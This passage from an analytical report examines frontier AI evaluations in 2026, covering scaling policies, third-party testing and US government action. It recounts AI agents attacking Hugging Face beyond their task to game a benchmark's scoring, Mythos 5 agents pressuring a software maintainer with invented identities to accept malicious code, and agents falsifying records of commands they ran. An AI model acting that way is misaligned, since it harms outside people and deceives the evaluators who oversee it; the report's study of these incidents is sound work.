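OpenAI then gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11 and wound down the next day.

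The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Such tasks may have been common, since the makers of ExploitGym told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws could be exploited in the required way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They could already produce correct answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Early accounts, such as Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, had said that the agents wanted the answers to the benchmark. Some agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

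The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data. The company said it had found no sign of changes to its public models. When *Scientific American* reported on the incident, the company was still checking whether the intruder had also accessed customers' data.

The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. They also found that in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated, an agent had made small falsifications so that it appeared to have run a different command. Evaluators depend on these records to tell whether a high score is genuine.

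The break-in is stronger evidence of capability than any score on a practice network, because Hugging Face was a working company that had not agreed to be a target. It is weaker evidence of what one criminal with one chatbot could do, because hundreds of agents worked on it at once, without the usual safeguards and with far more computing power than most attackers could afford. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thought the attack used no wholly new method but stood out for the ability to combine several flaws and keep going. Oliver Buckley of Loughborough University said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that security researchers find flaws every day, but that this system treated the internet as one more obstacle between it and its goal.

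### AISI's own incident

Later that month AISI had its own incident while running seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. On July 28 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

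In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. One agent had left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had to escape. It had not told them to leave real people alone. Some runs had faulty instructions that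 made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, though agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish whether the agents knew the people they were deceiving were real.

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, stopped related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It now plans to monitor such tests as they happen and to require a reason for each grant of internet access. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made this kind of unsanctioned attack on software projects more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Simulations are a much safer way to study the behavior, but a model that recognizes one might act differently.

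Other evaluators had similar trouble. OpenAI reported that a test by Irregular was connected to the internet by mistake, and that a model attacked a real website, treating it as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Claude models were told they had no internet access when they did. All four involved tests from a single outside partner.

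### Khlaaf's reply

Khlaaf thinks people drew the wrong lesson from the Hugging Face break-in. In an interview excerpted in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?*, she said that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the break-in entirely. She believes talk of machines going rogue lets OpenAI escape responsibility and makes its products seem unstoppable. She had earlier pointed out that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could reach a service for downloading software.

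Several people who take the danger more seriously also criticize the test's engineering. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world, although he did not know the details of its set-up. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had said in April that nobody needed Mythos to find the flaws it found, also blamed OpenAI's security. But he dismissed the theory that companies stage such failures for publicity, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

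Khlaaf's point about prevention is convincing, although better protection would not have made the models less capable. Her explanation also has to account for why OpenAI, at least one specialist testing firm and AISI, which exists to study these risks, all failed to contain their tests that summer. If basic precautions are enough but skilled organizations keep omitting them, capable models will sometimes get out of tests until somebody enforces the precautions. That supports both her wider case for outside oversight and the evaluators who say that the models have become hard to handle safely.

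### Do scores predict harm?

In 2026, high test scores were fairly good evidence that a model could attack real systems. The models that scored highest on the benchmarks also found previously unknown flaws in current products, and models from the same generation broke into Hugging Face. Scores were less informative about attacks on well-defended targets. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges, and the public still knows little about how well Hugging Face was protected.

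There is much less evidence on whether models that can attack real systems lead to more harm. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed. Skeptics took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, but it could equally mean that GPT-5.5's safeguards worked or that few criminals had learned to use it. Some attacks also take months to be discovered.

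Epoch AI expected that if abilities like the Mythos models' became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A published fix shows attackers roughly where the flaw is, and they can then try to write an exploit before everyone has installed the fix. A model that is good at writing exploits leaves defenders less time to install it.

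Defenders who get such a model early can also use it to find flaws before attackers do, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. One partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, said leading models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (staged attacks meant to expose weaknesses) in under three weeks. Its report doesn't show how many real attacks this testing prevented.

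Open models may offer a clearer comparison than the release of GPT-5.5, because users can remove their safeguards. AISI found in July that the best open models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap held, open models would reach Mythos Preview's April level between August and November 2026, though AISI cautioned that they might not match so large a jump on schedule. Cost would deter few attackers, since a full attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $46 with one leading open model and $1.19 with another, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

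Once such models have been available for a year or so, safeguards and restricted access will no longer explain a lack of harm. If successful attacks have not increased by then, either defenders have kept up or the tests measure something attackers already had enough of. A sharp increase in successful attacks, especially on the small, poorly defended networks that AISI's ranges imitate, would be the best evidence so far that the tests predict real damage.

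## What companies did when models approached the thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for them. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold but that it had been very unsure whether they had passed it. In those cases it had applied the safeguards anyway.

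Anthropic published plans for its safeguards in October 2024. Programs called classifiers would check each request, and each answer as the model wrote it, and could block either. Slower programs would search conversations afterward for signs of misuse. Vetted customers could get looser filters. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic would require more than one person to authorize access to them.

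Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which from May 14 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that someone trying to build a weapon was more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it had to meet it, which gives outsiders a reason to distrust the standard.

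OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the model as "High" in biology and applied the safeguards for that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three months earlier, it had judged o3 to be just short of High. In February 2026, it took the same precautionary approach to cybersecurity with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

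### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

The original design required safeguards once a model did well enough on tests chosen in advance. By 2025 both companies were adding safeguards on weaker evidence, when they could not show that the model lacked the capability.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the preset tests in its policy with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It explained that preset tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped the sixfold buffer between its tests and the danger level because nobody could say with confidence how large it should be. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed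 to establish the buffer, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

This change partly answers a common complaint. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a writer connected with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations take the burden of proof off AI companies. The new trigger puts much of that burden back on them, although each company still decides whether its own proof is enough.

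Weak evidence can justify a light precaution more easily than a burdensome one. Suppose safeguards impose a burden of 100 units and prevent all the harm from a dangerous model, which would otherwise be 1,000 units. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10 percent. If the only adequate response is instead a long pause with a burden of 600 units, the chance must exceed 60 percent, so a result that easily justifies safeguards may fall far short of justifying a pause. But someone who puts the harm at 10,000 units would accept the pause at 6 percent. Two people can therefore interpret an ambiguous result in the same way and agree on safeguards, but disagree about whether to pause.

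Once models pass all the quick biology tests, a developer usually can't rule out danger for any later model of similar or greater ability, and safeguards become routine. That may be a good outcome, but the tests then do little to distinguish one model from the next.

Companies also decide how much doubt to accept about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was for a model that could do all the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. The company reached this conclusion even though doubt of this kind had been enough to trigger the safeguards in biology. It did publish a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, which included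 some of the material it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 contains no such general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

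The most detailed outside account is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The table combines their comparison with the text of version 3.4 of the RSP.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless a competitor is going ahead without equivalent safeguards | No general promise to pause; delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
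| Help for novices with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automation of AI research | A threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one | A single threshold, at roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress |
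| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic added the exception in the first row in 2024. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. As Williams and Freund explain, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

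Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply only to models that could transform the pace of research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

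Anthropic replaced its old requirements for future models with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals, and it grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with several months of outside submissions. A nonbinding goal can evidently lead a company to do the work, at least when the work doesn't delay a product.

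Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Otherwise, outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

The company also kept rewording that research threshold, which it admits has been hard to define. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic specified in July that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with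 AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Under the July wording, that finding is not enough by itself to cross the threshold, although it is close to a doubling, because it compares progress with and without AI's help.

### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

When Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, it listed what it had hoped the original would do. The policy was supposed to make Anthropic's staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and to lead competitors to adopt similar policies. At each threshold, evidence from tests was supposed to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had expected to need their help by the time the most demanding safeguards were required.

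Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. It says it developed its classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and that the whole standard was feasible at reasonable cost. This is Anthropic's own account, but it fits Painter's observation that safety teams at AI companies got more money once a release depended on them. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months; OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. METR was promoting the same idea, and Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the Seoul summit, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit.

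Thresholds mostly failed to create the agreement that people had hoped for. A company can't easily persuade its competitors to spend money on a danger when it is unsure whether its own model is dangerous, and Anthropic's test results fell into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported the 153-person laboratory trial in the hope of better evidence, but the trial's results were also ambiguous, and they were out of date by the time the trial finished.

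This is a serious admission, because supporters had valued the tests largely as a way to settle arguments. Anthropic had tried defining thresholds by precise tests fixed in advance, but these turned out to be poor guides to the real danger. It had also tried describing thresholds in words, which left room for argument about whether a model had reached them.

Anthropic gave two other reasons for the rewrite. Governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness first, and some safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. On the second point, it cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

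### Realism or a broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. The old policy had a similar flaw. Reaching a higher threshold would have placed large burdens on Anthropic, so it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on ambiguous tests, because the people who interpret the results also bear the consequences of an unwelcome interpretation.

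They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it is costly, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic says the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead would get much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They argue that if the obstacle is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

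Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it was better to announce the change than to break the policy quietly later. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when they decided whether to support the company or work there. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had once rebuked a critic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company still owes an explanation of why it made the promise.

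Anthropic's policy always allowed for revision, and from 2024 it included an exception for careless competitors. This supports the later versions but is a weak defense of abandoning the first, because in 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. Competition is now its main reason for the change. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, says the company misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026. That explains the change, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to take the original promise at face value.

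A harsher reading is that voluntary thresholds never bound anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for more than 20 years, said he had never put the slightest trust in the policy. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the probability stood at about zero. Much of the work of evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo was supposed to show when a company's commitments required it to act, but Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic will fall back on its own impressions when models pass the tests.

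In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards that their policies called for, on evidence they could have explained away. Those safeguards were affordable, but the higher thresholds would have required far more expensive ones, and Anthropic changed its policy before it reached them. This record suggests that the thresholds did constrain the companies, but only when the required safeguards were not too expensive.

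### The rest of the industry

OpenAI had already revised its framework in April 2025, cutting its four risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical", and dropping its thresholds for persuasion. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a danger much like persuasion. Either decision may have been reasonable, but together they show that the companies did not agree on which capabilities needed a threshold.

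Exceptions based on what competitors have done can weaken standards throughout an industry. If four companies in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and each judges its model only by what it adds to the existing danger, every increase will look small and no company will be responsible for the total. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measured risk against their competitors in this way.

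That study, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Some companies had weakened commitments without explaining why.

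The scores measure what companies wrote down, and their practice may be better or worse. They depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is, and the scoring involved judgment. Anthropic's score predates version 3. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written, so a vague framework is a weakness even at a company that behaves well.

The best evidence on how companies acted comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center. The center's researchers collected 449 evaluations of leading models published by government institutes, academics and testing organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 separate findings. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might be a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks, and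 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate public response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had explicitly linked to the finding.

The 86 percent figure is an upper limit on the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company that fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the people who found the problem, would count as not responding. The figure is much better evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, like those that cover food, medicines and transport.

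Outside groups also run a minority of the tests behind release decisions. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that the developers had run 68 percent of them. Developers also funded some of the outside groups that tested their models. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading companies called for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They asked that payment to evaluators not depend on their findings and that evaluators keep full control of what they publish. Anthropic agreed to an arrangement with METR the next month.

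### Whether a result ever stopped anything

Test results led Anthropic and OpenAI to add filters against help with biological weapons, and led Anthropic to write reports on sabotage. Anthropic also limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what the model could do in cybersecurity. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company based that decision on its judgment of a result rather than on a rule it had set beforehand.

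As of early December 2026, there is no clear public case of a company halting a model's development because a test showed that the model had crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. This alone doesn't prove that the policies failed, because an if-then commitment doesn't require a pause if the safeguards are ready in time, as Anthropic's were in May 2025. A commitment is better tested when safeguards are late or very expensive, and the closest example so far is Anthropic's decision to rewrite its policy.

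The nearest thing to a pause came on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using any new model to help build its successors, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He said the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff moved to safety work.

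The delay weakens the claim that no leading company will ever slow down alone. In June, Anthropic had warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). How much the delay hurt Anthropic is hard to judge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. AI safety advocates were also increasingly criticizing the company, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), so it had other reasons to make such a gesture.

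The delay was also not the result of an if-then commitment. Amodei said that neither a safety incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it, and he did not cite a threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for controlling the speed of AI development as a whole through laws that would include speed limits, risk assessments and testing. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) grants that Anthropic sometimes accepts a disadvantage to do the right thing, but considers even the company's best practices badly inadequate. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

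Amodei said the delay would continue past January if he was not satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety and security. An extension tied to a published test result would be much closer to the pause the company promised in 2023.

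## Whether evaluation results changed government policy

Anthropic had hoped that test results would persuade governments to act as models reached each threshold. Some supporters of dangerous-capability evaluations claim more broadly that governments took catastrophic risk seriously because the tests had made it measurable. If so, we would expect governments to have acted after strong results appeared, cited them, and treated models with similar scores alike. Little of this happened in 2023 or 2025, and only some of it did in 2026.

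### 2023: policy before results

At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced their AI Safety Institutes the same week, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit.

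Officials had almost no test results that showed such a danger. The Alignment Research Center's evaluators had found an OpenAI model too confused to carry out a plan. RAND and OpenAI did not publish their inconclusive studies of biological attack planning until the following January. Biden's order, written for a government without good tests, required developers to submit the results of their own safety tests but did not have the government run independent ones, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a temporary measure of size until officials could define something better.

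Other events explain the timing more easily. ChatGPT had made advanced AI familiar to the public in the previous year. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Planned measurement still mattered in 2023. When Michelle Donelan promised to make the discussion more empirical, she was describing what the new British institute would do, so the worry led to the tests. The prospect of measuring the danger may plausibly have made it easier for ministers to spend money on a speculative worry, but this is a weaker claim than supporters usually make.

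### 2025: stronger results and a retreat

Over the next two years, the results became more worrying, but US policy became less restrictive. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three days later he signed a new one that, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, effectively ended the testing requirements. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had become a cover for censorship and regulation.

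By then o3 had outscored most expert virologists, and Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The reasons Vance and Lutnick gave were about innovation, censorship and the motives of large companies, and did not address findings like these. The change of president explains the reversal much better than any test result does.

The reversal was incomplete, though. CAISI kept evaluating models and published an assessment of China's DeepSeek (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The government still had people who knew how to test models when the White House became interested in testing again.

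### The response to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Within a month, the White House was discussing government review of new models before release, an idea its officials had mocked. Platformer attributes the change to Mythos. However, one of Axios' two sources for its account of the safety review said that a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by government agencies was in the works before Mythos appeared. That plan was much narrower than what followed.

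Officials had better evidence than in 2023. They could read the UK institute's independent tests as well as Anthropic's own report. The US National Security Agency was also using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, so some of the government's own specialists could see what it did. But officials also had other interests in the model. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, citing both security and a fear that Anthropic would not have enough computing power left to serve the government.

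On May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers may supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

CAISI lost influence soon after this apparent victory for evaluation. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that CAISI had to take the announcement down shortly after posting it, while the White House worked out its own order. Officials had reportedly pushed out its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had ousted Burns's successor as well. Officials including the national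 cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Gizmodo. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the center publish again. The order to stop publishing suggests that the government did not want test results to settle arguments.

### The June 2 order

On May 20, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft order that would have had developers share their models with the government at least 90 days before release. Trump canceled it, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. The order he signed on June 2 cut the period to at most 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the adviser David Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary, while others in the administration wanted it mandatory.

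The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the closest the federal government has come to an if-then commitment. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

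The order therefore attaches a consequence to a capability threshold, but the threshold is secret, and the developer of a model that crosses it does not have to add safeguards or wait until they are ready. The order also bars using this scheme to create a mandatory license. It covers only cyberattack and does not mention biology, where companies had been reporting worrying results for longer. CAISI has no role, although the director of its parent agency is among the officials to be consulted.

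### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's strongest action came ten days later. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its newest Mythos model, with safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, then told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

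The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

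Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the jailbreak showed. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood the jailbreak to consist essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the response went far beyond the findings. But officials felt they had "proof" of a national security problem, according to a Politico account quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

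An if-then rule would have narrowed the dispute to whether the jailbreak gave ordinary users abilities above a stated level, but no such level had been published. An administration official told Axios that Mythos had set the bar, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the government. This was a kind of if-then rule, but the official stated it only after the government had acted, and defined the level by one company's product.

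Anthropic says that before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and several private groups had helped its staff attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and that none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew the launch date and did not object. The government could still reasonably react to a new finding, since a failed search for jailbreaks never proves that there are none. But if Anthropic's account is right, the government took about a day to give one company's report more weight than weeks of organized testing.

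Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, gave Congress a different explanation in July. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026). If CAISI did assess the jailbreak, its results may have mattered a great deal, but nobody outside the government can tell because officials had stopped CAISI from publishing.

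The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also said for years that using software remotely was not an export. One of the two powers it cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

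On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls but kept the right to reimpose them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. He did not cite any test that the models had failed on June 12 and passed on June 30.

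### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

OpenAI faced a similar restriction without a directive. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House asked it in late June to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first time the government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and the administration cleared a broad release about two weeks later.

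The White House finished the framework required by the June order at the start of August, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It covers tests of hacking ability, and companies can decline to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration did not publish the framework, so what outsiders know comes mostly from leaks reported in articles such as Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026). The framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either criterion. During the review the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it.

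The framework leaves out open models, which is hard to justify by capability alone. The best open models are only months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, and their users can remove the safeguards. A rule based on test results would presumably cover any model that scored high enough.

Critics from across the political spectrum think the government now has a licensing system with no published rules. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argues that Congress never authorized such a system and that a president could use it to favor one company or party, for instance by giving only one party's national committee early access to a model before an election. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration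 seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) said that keeping the framework secret was contrary to the rule of law. Heath (2026) had already warned in June, in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

Kessler's testimony supports the view that the scheme is voluntary mainly in name. When asked what would make the next company come forward, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not.

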